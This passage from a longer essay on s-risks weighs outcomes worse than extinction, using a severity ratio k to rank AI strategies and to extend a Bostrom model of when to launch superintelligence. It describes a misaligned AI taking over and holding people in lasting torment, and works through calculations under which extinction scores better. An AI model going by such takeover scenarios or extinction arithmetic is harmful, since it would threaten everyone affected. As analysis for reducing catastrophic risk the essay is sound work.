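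In our own experience, though, the worst pain seems stronger than the best pleasure. Shulman replies with an evolutionary explanation: a fatal injury reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than a single sexual encounter increases it, so the pain of deadly injuries may be more intense than the pleasure of sex. A designer of artificial minds wouldn't face that constraint. One commenter objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pleasure may be intrinsically harder to produce. Shulman answered that evolved animals feel pain when their bodies malfunction, but artificial minds needn't be built that way.

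Knutsson (2017) doubts that the question is clear enough to answer. He compares it to asking whether a joule of energy could produce more fear or more pride, when nobody has said what one unit of either would be. He adds that dolorium might take fewer resources to build than hedonium even if both ran equally efficiently. Equal totals also wouldn't mean equal intensity, since a computer could produce a large total from many mild experiences.

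Even if Shulman is right, *k* is 1 only when the same resources go into producing feelings in both futures. He expects computers designed for other tasks to produce far less pleasure or pain than hedonium or dolorium. A future full of unhappy digital workers would then have a *k* far below 1 when compared with a future of hedonium, but its *k* could be enormous when compared with an ordinary happy civilisation on Earth.

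Other people give suffering more weight than equally intense happiness, so their *w* is above 1. At the extreme, *w* is infinite. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows how someone could reach that view from premises that sound mild:

1. Enough lives that are slightly worse than nothing can outweigh any number of happy lives.
2. Some number of lives in agony is worse than any number of lives that are slightly worse than nothing.
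3. So some number of lives in agony outweighs any number of happy lives.

The second premise means that no number of slightly bad lives could add up to the agony. The premise is plausible if you compare torture with mild boredom, but someone who thinks small harms add up can reject the premise and keep a finite *w*.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* cites the Epicurean view that happiness is the absence of suffering. On this view, the best possible future is worth zero, so *k* is undefined because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. People who hold this view need a different unit, such as a year of severe pain.

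### What surveys find about the weight of suffering

In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues asked Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some happy and some unhappy, and say what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than not. An answer of 75% means three happy people for each unhappy one, which suggests giving unhappiness about three times the weight of happiness.

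| Experiences compared | Participants | Average share who must be happy | Happy people per unhappy person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings like falling in love, against feelings like torture | 474, in two versions | 76% | 3.1 |
| Extreme happiness, against extreme suffering | 356, in four versions | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mild happiness, against mild suffering | Same study | 65% | 1.8 |
| Mild happiness, against mild suffering of exactly equal intensity | 278, in two versions | 62% | 1.6 |

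The last row is the best evidence about *w*, because participants had to accept that the people in the imagined world would consider an hour of each feeling, taken together, neutral overall. The most common answer was 51%, which is the answer expected from someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally. The first row probably reflects intensity as well as weight, since many people would consider torture a stronger feeling than falling in love.

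Participants' answers also depended too little on the intensity of happiness and suffering to be treated as measurements. In one version, the happy people were mildly happy and the unhappy people suffered extremely. If "mildly" means 10 on a scale where "extremely" means 100, weighting happiness and suffering equally requires 91% to be happy, but the average answer was 82%. With extreme happiness and mild suffering, equal weighting requires only 9%, but the average answer was 62%. Many people may have felt that a good world should have a happy majority, however strong the feelings are.

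The asymmetry disappeared in another experiment, where 157 people judged how adding one person would change a world of a million neutral lives. They thought an extremely happy person improved the world about as much as an extremely unhappy one worsened it. Caviola and colleagues also describe a much smaller pilot by Rozin and Royzman that suggests pain counts for more than pleasure. Fourteen people considered pressing a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and somebody else ten minutes of intense pleasure. All refused, and nobody would change their mind for less than 800 minutes of pleasure. When the pleasure went to more people instead of lasting longer, all but one said no number of people would be enough. But people may refuse to hurt a stranger even when they think the result would be better overall.

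Stijn Bruers, one of two reviewers of the Caviola study, offered a simple alternative explanation, according to Reinstein's summary of the reviews. The survey asked what would make a world positive, and people may have wanted a clear majority of happy people before calling it positive. If they would also want a clear majority of unhappy people before calling a world negative, they may weigh happiness and unhappiness equally. The other reviewer objected that an average of very different moral views may not be a view that anyone holds.

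The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* presents the results as support for the Center's priorities. The results give some support to a weight above 1. But a weight between 1 and 3 affects *k* far less than the number of minds does, since that number could differ by a factor of a billion between two plausible futures.

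### When a tiny probability decides everything

If *k* has no upper limit, an outcome can determine the result of the calculation however unlikely it is. If a good future is worth 100 points, a one-in-a-billion chance of a hell with a *k* of a trillion subtracts 100,000. Even if the probability were a thousand times lower, it would still subtract 100 points.

The same thing can happen without such an extreme *k*. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a hell with *k* = 10, a 0.01% chance of one with *k* = 100, and each further tenfold increase in *k* makes the outcome ten times less likely. Each row then subtracts one point, so a scheme with a thousand rows loses a thousand points, and the answer depends on how many rows its author includes.

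This is a serious problem because nobody can tell a probability of one in a billion from one in a trillion. The choice would depend on a guess, and anyone could change it by describing a worse hell. The same reasoning could also count against taking a precaution, since the precaution might itself have a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing the hell. If *w* is infinite, even the smallest difference in probability outweighs everything else.

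Physics partly limits *k*. If the good future already uses every reachable resource, the bad one can't use more, so a very high *k* has to come from greater intensity, greater weight or a more efficient way of producing feelings. This limit doesn't apply if the scheme's good future is a modest one on Earth.

A more general reply is that value is bounded. If nothing can be worse than −1,000, a one-in-a-million risk can never subtract more than 0.001 points from the expected value. The drawback is that once one galaxy of torment has brought value close to this floor, a second hardly matters. Where the floor is set can also decide the result, as it does in health economics.

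The bound has to apply to suffering as well as happiness. DiGiovanni describes a common view on which each extra happy life adds less value as the population grows, while each extra miserable life is as bad as the last. On that view, *k* grows without limit as the universe gets larger, because the total value of happy lives levels off while the total badness of miserable lives keeps growing.

Another option is to ignore very small probabilities, such as those below one in a million. But the result then depends on how a scheme divides the outcomes. Twenty routes to hell with a probability of one in two million each would all be ignored, while a single row that combined them, at one in 100,000, would count. The rule also works badly when many people follow it. If 1,000 developers each accept a one-in-a-million chance of creating a hell, the total risk is about 0.1%. And the rule justifies leaving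 out the tier only if somebody shows that the tier's total probability is below the threshold, which nobody has done.

The third option is to report results for a range of *k*. This doesn't solve the underlying problem, because the top of the range acts as a floor on value, and if the best strategy changes within the range, users still have to choose. But they can see where the floor is and move it. A range is therefore the best choice for a scheme whose users have different values. The scheme can add bounded value or a probability threshold as a stated assumption.

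### How to report *k* in a scheme

A range from 1 to 1,000 covers a wide variety of assumptions without making expected value depend mostly on outcomes with a one-in-a-billion probability. The table gives one way to reach each value. The last column gives the chance of the bad outcome that would lower expected value as much as a 10% chance of extinction, if the alternative in both cases is the good future.

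| *k* | Value, with the good future at 100 | One set of assumptions | Chance that costs as much as a 10% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | As many minds, for as long and with equally intense feelings; suffering has no extra weight | 5% |
| 10 | −1,000 | As many minds, but suffering is five times as intense and counts double | 0.9% |
| 100 | −10,000 | The same, with ten times as many minds | 0.1% |
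| 1,000 | −100,000 | The same, with a hundred times as many minds | 0.01% |

The author should say which good future the numbers refer to and give *w* separately from the other three factors, so that readers can substitute their own value for it. If a hell is plainly smaller than the good future, a row for *k* below 1 is worth adding.

The four values are better kept separate than averaged. If all four seem equally likely, their average is 278, and nine tenths of that comes from the top row, so averaging them amounts to choosing a *k* close to the worst case.

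Each *k* also needs its own probability. In the invented estimate from the previous section, the total chance of an outcome worse than extinction was 0.5%. Suppose futures with a *k* of 1 have a 0.49% chance and futures with a *k* of 1,000 have a 0.01% chance. Together they subtract 0.49 + 10 = 10.49 points. Applying a *k* of 1,000 to the whole 0.5% would subtract 500 points, nearly 50 times too much.

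For readers who think no amount of happiness can offset extreme suffering, no finite *k* is right, and using a huge number would hide the disagreement. The author can give them the probability of extreme suffering on a separate line, including suffering in futures that rank above extinction on other views. They can then compare strategies by that probability first and use expected value to break ties.

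## Recalculating which strategies come out best

Once a scheme has probabilities and a severity ratio for outcomes worse than extinction, you can use them to compare strategies. With a good future worth 1 and extinction worth 0, the expected value of the future is

value = P(good) × 1 + P(extinction) × 0 − P(worse) × *k*

where P(worse) is the chance of a future worse than extinction. A mediocre future can go in as a fraction of a good one, so a 10% chance of a future worth 0.1 adds one percentage point to P(good).

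Some strategies raise both P(good) and P(worse). If you prevent a pandemic that would have killed everyone, you save the people who might build a utopia and also the people who might build a hell. A strategy like this raises expected value only if

*k* < rise in P(good) ÷ rise in P(worse)

Suppose a plan raises P(good) from 50% to 60% and P(worse) from 0.1% to 0.2%. The increases are 10 and 0.1 percentage points, so the break-even *k* is 100. On the earlier scale, where a good future is worth 100, the plan gains 9 at *k* = 10 and loses 90 at *k* = 1,000.

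Someone who thinks *k* is 3 and someone who thinks it is 50 should both accept the plan, so they don't need to settle which value is right.

The test is reversed for a strategy that lowers both probabilities, which is worth taking only if *k* is above the ratio. A strategy that raises P(good) and lowers P(worse) is worth taking whatever *k* is.

This calculation depends on the change in P(worse), which nobody can measure. The break-even *k* is about 1,000 if the plan raises P(worse) by 0.01 points, but only 10 if the plan raises it by 1 point. For several of the strategies below, even the direction of the change is unclear.

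### Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) shows how much the missing tier can matter. Bostrom works out when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive if they care only about the length and quality of existing people's lives. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared our goals might cure ageing and disease.

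In his simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people live for another 40 years on average. If the launch succeeds, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a chance *x* of failure, launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

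which is true whenever *x* is below 97.1%. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the limit rises to 98.6%. The result depends heavily on the long lives, though. If life expectancy rises only from 40 years to 60, with no change in quality, the limit is 33.3%.

No one in this model can lose more than the 40 years they would otherwise have had. Bostrom gives life a positive quality before and after the launch, so no outcome can be worse than death. He also sets aside topics he calls "arcane", including digital minds with moral status.

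He does briefly consider people who survive under a misaligned AI. He says the highest tolerable chance of misalignment could plausibly be 100%, because *x* is the chance of extinction and it is far from certain that a misaligned AI would kill everyone. For example, suppose misalignment is certain but people have a 10% chance of surviving it and living for 1,400 years. They would then live 140 years on average, which is more than 40. But the argument works only if the survivors have lives worth living.

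### Adding outcomes worse than death to the model

Bostrom's paper does not contain the extension that follows, and none of its figures are his. Let *y* be the chance that the launch leaves everyone alive for 1,400 years that are *k* times as bad as the good years would be good. Launching is then better than never launching if

(1 − *x* − *y*) × 1,400 − *k* × *y* × 1,400 > 40

which simplifies to

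*x* + (1 + *k*)*y* < 0.971

A percentage point of *y* therefore counts 1 + *k* times as much as a point of *x*. The table gives the highest acceptable *y* for several values of *x*.

| Chance of extinction (*x*) | Highest *y* at *k* = 1 | At *k* = 10 | At *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46.1% | 8.4% | 0.91% |
| 20% | 38.6% | 7.0% | 0.76% |
| 50% | 23.6% | 4.3% | 0.47% |
| 90% | 3.6% | 0.65% | 0.07% |

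Adding a modest tier of outcomes worse than extinction doesn't overturn Bostrom's result. With *y* at 0.5%, the total in the earlier invented estimate, and *k* at 10, the highest acceptable chance of extinction falls from 97.1% to 91.6%. At *k* = 100 it falls to 46.6%, which most people would still find shockingly high.

*k* is probably also smaller here than in a comparison of whole civilisations. The good and bad outcomes involve the same people for the same number of years, so *k* depends only on how intense the suffering is and how much weight it gets. *k* could be much higher if the misery lasted longer. Most deaths among healthy young adults have external causes, such as accidents, and a captor with very advanced technology could prevent these and make suicide impossible. If the misery lasted 14,000 years, *k* would be ten times as high. But an AI whose goal was human flourishing could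 use the same technology to lengthen good lives.

The claim that people might accept AI that is certain to be misaligned is less secure. In the example with a 10% chance of survival and *k* = 10, launching stops being worthwhile if survival has more than a 6.5% chance of being miserable.

Age also matters less when torment is a possible outcome. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have little to lose and may not live to see a later one. In his simplest model, someone with five years left would accept a 99.6% chance of extinction. But she could lose as much as a child would if the AI kept everyone alive in torment. At *k* = 10, she should refuse the launch if the chance of torment is above about 9%, even with no chance of extinction. This supports Miller's suggestion that lasting torment would worry an ageing leader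 more than death does.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's other models let people delay the launch while safety research makes it less risky. In one of them, the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting too long is costly, because people keep dying of ordinary causes. The best time to launch is when *x* has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the annual death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6%. A risk that starts at 20% gets there in about eight months.

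Replacing *x* with the weighted risk, *x* + (1 + *k*)*y*, accounts for outcomes worse than death. Suppose *x* starts at 20%, *y* starts at 1%, and research reduces both at the same rate.

| Case | Weighted risk at the start | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| No outcome worse than death | 20% | 8 months |
| *k* = 10 | 31% | 4.8 years |
| *k* = 100 | 121% | 17.8 years |

(The weighted risk isn't a probability, so it can be above 100%.)

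These delays assume that safety research reduces the chance of hellish outcomes as quickly as it reduces the chance of extinction. If it reduces only the chance of extinction, and *y* stays at 1%, the best delay at *k* = 10 is shorter, at 1.8 years, because waiting no longer reduces one of the risks. At *k* = 100, the best choice is never to launch, because a 1% chance of misery would cancel out even a guarantee against extinction.

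In Bostrom's most detailed models, the best strategy is usually to move quickly until the technology exists and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest then, because researchers can test the real system. A late pause is also a good time to look for reversed goals and other near misses, which may not exist in earlier systems. But testers would have to look for these specifically, since a system can become less likely to kill everyone without becoming less likely to do something worse.

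### Objections to the timing paper

Most of the published criticism doesn't concern outcomes worse than extinction. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, even though Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many people to care about future generations. Most of Bostrom's analysis also leaves out what people want for anyone but themselves. Haggstrom thinks most people would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and he worries that policymakers will take Bostrom's paper literally.

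A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested the assumption about future generations. In the example where the best delay is eight months, people can expect to live for about 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for later generations, the best delay grows to 11 years. In every case in Bostrom's main table of delays, the best delay becomes at least four years. So slight concern for people who don't yet exist changes the best delay about as much as a 1% chance of misery with a *k* between 10 and 100.

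Other commenters do raise worse outcomes. One argues that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* neglects the possibility that large numbers of people end up in inescapable servitude, perhaps because the powerful align an AI to themselves. Another says that fates worse than death are "hardly arcane", since they happen every day. The commenter also points out that medicine as advanced as Bostrom imagines would let people inflict much worse fates than they can now. This is a good objection, because the model includes the benefits of that technology but not the harms it would make possible.

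Bostrom replies to his critics that he didn't intend the paper as a complete guide. He writes in the comments that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but it could be one part of a more plausible view. He also denies that the simplest model shows a 97% risk to be "acceptable", and the paper concludes that the analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy. It would be unfair to call the omission a mistake when he announces it. But anyone who quotes the 97% should say that it applies only to a quick death, and that the limit for a lasting hell could be below 1%.

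### Seven strategies

A strategy's effect on the risk of extinction is a poor guide to its effect on the risk of outcomes worse than extinction. The table compares seven broad strategies. The directions of the effects are judgments based on how each strategy works, and nobody has measured them.

| Strategy | Effect on P(extinction) | Effect on P(worse) | When it raises expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
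| General extinction prevention, such as stopping pandemics | Down | Slightly up, because some surviving civilisations go very badly | Only if survival is good on balance |
| Alignment research | Down | Down, unless it leads to near misses or helps a cruel ruler | For every *k* if P(worse) falls; otherwise only below the break-even |
| Delay | Down, if people use the time well | Up or down, depending on who enforces it | For every *k* if P(worse) falls; otherwise only below the break-even |
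| Preventing seizures of power | Little change | Down | For every *k*, unless it makes good futures less likely |
| Defusing threats between AIs | Little change | Down | For every *k*, if it works as intended |
| Fail-safe design | May go up | Down | For every *k*, if it turns hells into empty worlds at no other cost |
| Protecting digital minds | Little change | Down | For every *k*, unless it gets in the way of controlling dangerous AIs |

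Fail-safe design, such as Yudkowsky's advice to keep an AI's goals far from any description of a hell, looks worst in a scheme that stops at extinction. Suppose the design turns a 0.1% chance of permanent misery into a 0.1% chance of extinction. If the scheme counts misery as captivity, worth 10, the change looks like a small loss. If misery is instead worth −500, the change is a gain of 0.5. But if builders also had to give up an AI that could have created a much better world, the design would be worthwhile only above some value of *k*.

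### Is it good to prevent extinction in general?

Suppose an intervention prevents extinction without changing anything else about the future. Its value is then just the expected value of survival, and the break-even *k* is

chance that a surviving civilisation is good ÷ chance that it is worse than extinction

If 89.5% of all possible futures are good and 0.5% are worse than extinction, the break-even is 179. If 2% of surviving civilisations are worse than extinction and the rest are good, the break-even is 49.

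Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, try to determine whether survival is good on balance. One approach they consider is to add up the welfare of every sentient being alive today and extrapolate. Most people seem glad to be alive, but someone who gives much weight to farmed animals could get a negative total. Extrapolation also assumes that the future will resemble the present, which is doubtful if most future minds are digital.

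DiGiovanni replied in 2021 that the expected value of preventing extinction isn't robustly positive, questioning both the ethical premises and the predictions about future civilisations. DiGiovanni concluded that reducing s-risks or improving the direction a surviving civilisation takes is more promising. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* also responds to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, and suggests that extinction may be the lesser evil. It is a useful list of doubts but weak evidence of what a neutral review would conclude, because its writers had committed in advance to arguing the critical side.

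The two sides disagree less than it seems, because preventing extinction can have positive expected value and still be a worse use of money than reducing s-risks. Whether its expected value is positive depends on the ratio above, but the best use of money also depends on how much each extra dollar achieves. DiGiovanni argues that far fewer people work on s-risks than on extinction, so the best opportunities are less likely to be taken. But some of the best ways to reduce s-risks may already have many supporters. For example, reducing political polarisation might help, but many people already work on that for other reasons.

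Fanciullo reports in *Why prevent human extinction?* that several theorists think we have reason to prevent extinction partly because humanity itself has value, apart from the welfare of future people. If they are right, even a mediocre surviving civilisation has some extra value, so the break-even *k* is higher.

How you prevent extinction also matters, because the worlds you save may not be typical. An asteroid threatens good and bad civilisations alike, so deflecting one saves a typical mix of them. But if a bunker keeps a few thousand people alive through a nuclear war, the survivors might rebuild with harsher values and more distrust, which would make a terrible future more likely than it is now. Better relations between nuclear powers would avoid this problem, and might lower both P(extinction) and P(worse).

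### Alignment research and delay

People who work on extinction risk from AI often put alignment research first, but DiGiovanni argues that aligning AI with human intentions seems neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks from AI. Some humans have terrible intentions that an aligned AI could carry out, and an AI that ignores what humans want could still have no reason to create minds that suffer.

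Alignment research still removes some routes to a hell. An AI that cares about people won't use them as miserable workers, and a well-aligned AI could help stop others from causing harm. But Tomasik's argument about near misses implies that partial progress could raise P(worse). If a programme cuts P(extinction) by 2 percentage points and raises P(worse) by 0.05 percentage points, the break-even *k* is 39. If it lowers P(worse) instead, it improves the expected outcome at every value of *k*. Funders who are unsure whether a programme would raise or lower P(worse) can favour work that reduces the harm from failures, such as tests for reversed goals.

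Delay has a similar range of effects. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. He doesn't present them as routes to outcomes worse than extinction, but at least three of them could lead there:

- An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where there is less oversight and a coup may be easier.
- A ban could leave the work to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states.
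- Enforcing a ban could require a strong system of control, which might make the future more totalitarian.

Suppose a delay cuts P(extinction) from 20% to 10%, but these dangers raise P(worse) from 0.5% to 1%. P(good) then rises by 9.5 points, and the break-even *k* is 19. In a scheme with no outcome worse than extinction, the same delay looks clearly beneficial.

The form of the delay therefore matters more once the tier is included. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, since this needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up, but a lead may last only a few months. A strict international ban could last much longer and might avoid the problem of military exemptions, but it carries more risk of permanent central control. A user with a high *k* should worry more about who would run the enforcement, even if that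 means accepting a shorter pause. A separate argument for delay is that a stronger AI would use living humans for less time, though this depends on several doubtful assumptions.

### Strategies that target the worst outcomes

The other four strategies in the table affect P(worse) more directly. DiGiovanni divides work on s-risks into *targeted* and *broad* approaches. Targeted approaches include designing AIs that are less prone to destructive conflict and near misses, studying decision theory, and improving security and coordination at AI labs. Broad approaches include promoting both norms against risking large-scale suffering and political institutions that encourage compromise. Targeted work has fewer ways to backfire because it changes fewer things, while broad work can help in futures that nobody predicted.

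Better security at AI labs is among the easiest strategies to justify. Someone who steals a powerful model might use it to seize power or release it carelessly, so preventing theft lowers both P(worse) and P(extinction). The case for better security also doesn't depend on whether software can suffer.

Preventing seizures of power usually means keeping several groups able to check one another. That should reduce the chance of a cruel and permanent ruler, but many competing powers may threaten each other or find it harder to agree on safety rules. If this raises the chance of an AI takeover, whether the strategy helps overall depends partly on whether a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover. The safest measures avoid this trade-off. For example, a company could require several people to approve any unusual use of its most powerful model, which would stop a rogue executive without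 starting a new race.

Surrogate goals and other ways to defuse threats could reduce P(worse) without changing the probability of extinction much, but badly designed ones might encourage extortion. Laws protecting digital minds could make a takeover more likely if they stopped developers from confining, testing and modifying an AI, which developers may need to do to find out whether it is dangerous. A law against creating huge numbers of digital workers before anyone knows whether they suffer wouldn't have this drawback.

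### Which rankings change with *k*

The same ratio can compare two strategies with each other. If strategy A does more than strategy B for P(good) but also adds more to P(worse), A is better only if

*k* < difference in their effects on P(good) ÷ difference in their effects on P(worse)

In this invented example, a funder can support only one of four programmes with equal budgets. The first three numeric columns show changes in percentage points, and the last four show the change in expected value when a good future is worth 100.

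| Programme | P(good) | P(extinction) | P(worse) | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | +1.95 | −2.00 | +0.05 | +1.90 | +1.45 | −3.05 | −48.05 |
| General extinction prevention | +0.99 | −1.00 | +0.01 | +0.98 | +0.89 | −0.01 | −9.01 |
| Preventing seizures of power | +0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.55 | +5.05 | +50.05 |
| Fail-safe design | 0 | +0.03 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.30 | +3.00 | +30.00 |

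At *k* = 1 and *k* = 10, alignment research ranks first and fail-safe design last. At *k* = 100, preventing seizures of power ranks first and alignment research last.

Preventing seizures of power overtakes alignment research as the best programme at *k* = 19, although alignment research keeps adding expected value until *k* reaches 39. Between those values, the funder should move the money to preventing seizures of power, even though both programmes do good. A funder who checked only whether each programme was better than nothing would see no reason to switch.

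Preventing seizures of power beats fail-safe design at every *k*, even beyond the table's range, because it raises P(good) more and reduces P(worse) more. This ranking therefore doesn't depend on how bad hell would be. It can still change if the probabilities are wrong, so the funder should check how large an error would reverse it. If fail-safe design cut P(worse) by 0.06 points instead of 0.03, it would come out ahead for any *k* above 5.

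Adding outcomes worse than extinction is generally most likely to reverse the ranking of two strategies when one prevents extinction and the other prevents those worse outcomes, and least likely to when both lower P(worse), the probability of those outcomes.

DiGiovanni, drawing partly on Lukas Gloor's 2018 work, lists three premises behind the priorities of people who give suffering the most weight. These are that we should try to influence the long-term future, that reducing intense suffering should be among our main aims there, and that the best way to reduce it is to avoid the worst plausible outcomes. Someone who accepts all three would rank general extinction prevention near the bottom. Alignment research would rank high only if it made terrible failures less likely, and strategies aimed directly at reducing P(worse) would come first.

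### Does this make extinction welcome?

Someone could use the formula to argue for extinction. If *k* × P(worse) is greater than P(good), survival has negative expected value, which makes it worse than extinction, valued at zero. With P(good) at 89.5% and P(worse) at 0.5%, this happens when *k* is above 179. Many people who take suffering seriously think *k* is at least that high.

Risk aversion can lead to the same conclusion at a much lower *k*. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that if we accept the consequentialism behind longtermism, we should use a decision theory that gives extra weight to the worst cases. Such theories sometimes recommend hastening extinction.

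Suppose survival has a 90% chance of leading to a good future and a 10% chance of a future with a *k* of 5. The ordinary expected value is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so survival is better than extinction. One risk-averse method squares the chance of avoiding the worst outcome, which treats the 90% as 81% and the 10% as 19%. Survival then scores 0.81 − 0.95 = −0.14, and extinction looks better.

These calculations leave out several things, including the harm to people alive today. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that even if creating happy people has no value, extinction would mean 7.6 billion premature deaths (the world's population when it was written). Most ethical views also forbid killing people to increase total value. A person can therefore think the future is bad on balance and still have very strong reasons to oppose extinction.

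#### Moral uncertainty

Few people are certain which ethical view is correct. This uncertainty doesn't automatically favour survival, even though extinction can't be undone if they turn out to be wrong. Suppose someone is 90% confident that *k* is 1 and 10% confident that it is 1,000. The average is about 101, and nearly all of it comes from the view she thinks is probably wrong. If she maximises expected value, that view could lead her to prefer extinction.

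An alternative is to imagine a *moral parliament*, in which each view has votes in proportion to how plausible it is. Views with a *k* of 1 and a *k* of 1,000 would vote differently on extinction, but both would vote to make terrible futures less likely. DiGiovanni makes a similar argument for reducing s-risks, which is good according to nearly all moral views, though it may not be the top priority of most.

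#### Cooperation

The same reasoning applies to real people with different values. Those who most want humanity to survive and those who most want to prevent suffering can both support the last two programmes in the table above. If suffering-focused groups also don't oppose work to prevent extinction, they give up something they may care about but gain allies who can help make the future less terrible.

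Trying to cause extinction would end that cooperation. Nearly everyone would rightly treat it as an attack, and groups that work on s-risks might lose any chance to influence governments or AI developers.

#### Keeping options open

Another reply is that survival, unlike extinction, always lets people learn more and change course. If future people conclude that their civilisation causes too much suffering, they can reform it.

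*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, part of a philosophy thesis, argues against relying on the option to change course later, and notes that Brauner and Grosse-Holz had made the case before. The main problem, as DiGiovanni explains, is that futures with astronomical suffering tend to be those in which people with ordinary human values have lost control. An AI may have taken over, or civilisations may have spread so far apart in space that they can't coordinate. The option would then be missing in the futures where it is most needed.

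Some outcomes worse than extinction would still have option value. For example, a society that used suffering digital workers out of ignorance could stop when it learned that they suffered. The simplest way to count this is to lower P(worse). If 2% of surviving civilisations would otherwise be worse than extinction, but half of those would reform early enough, P(worse) falls to 1% and the break-even *k* roughly doubles. Adding a separate bonus for option value would count the same benefit twice.

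#### Better alternatives to extinction

Even when the formula gives survival a negative value, extinction is rarely the best option. Suppose 2% of surviving civilisations are worse than extinction, with a *k* of 100, and the other 98% are good. Survival is then worth 98 − 200 = −102. If people can cut the 2% to 0.5%, survival is worth 99.5 − 50 = 49.5, compared with zero for extinction. The reduction is more valuable when *k* is higher, and at *k* = 1,000 it adds more than 1,500 points.

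Nobody can be confident that human extinction would leave the empty world that the formula values at zero, because an AI that killed everyone could then create minds that suffer.
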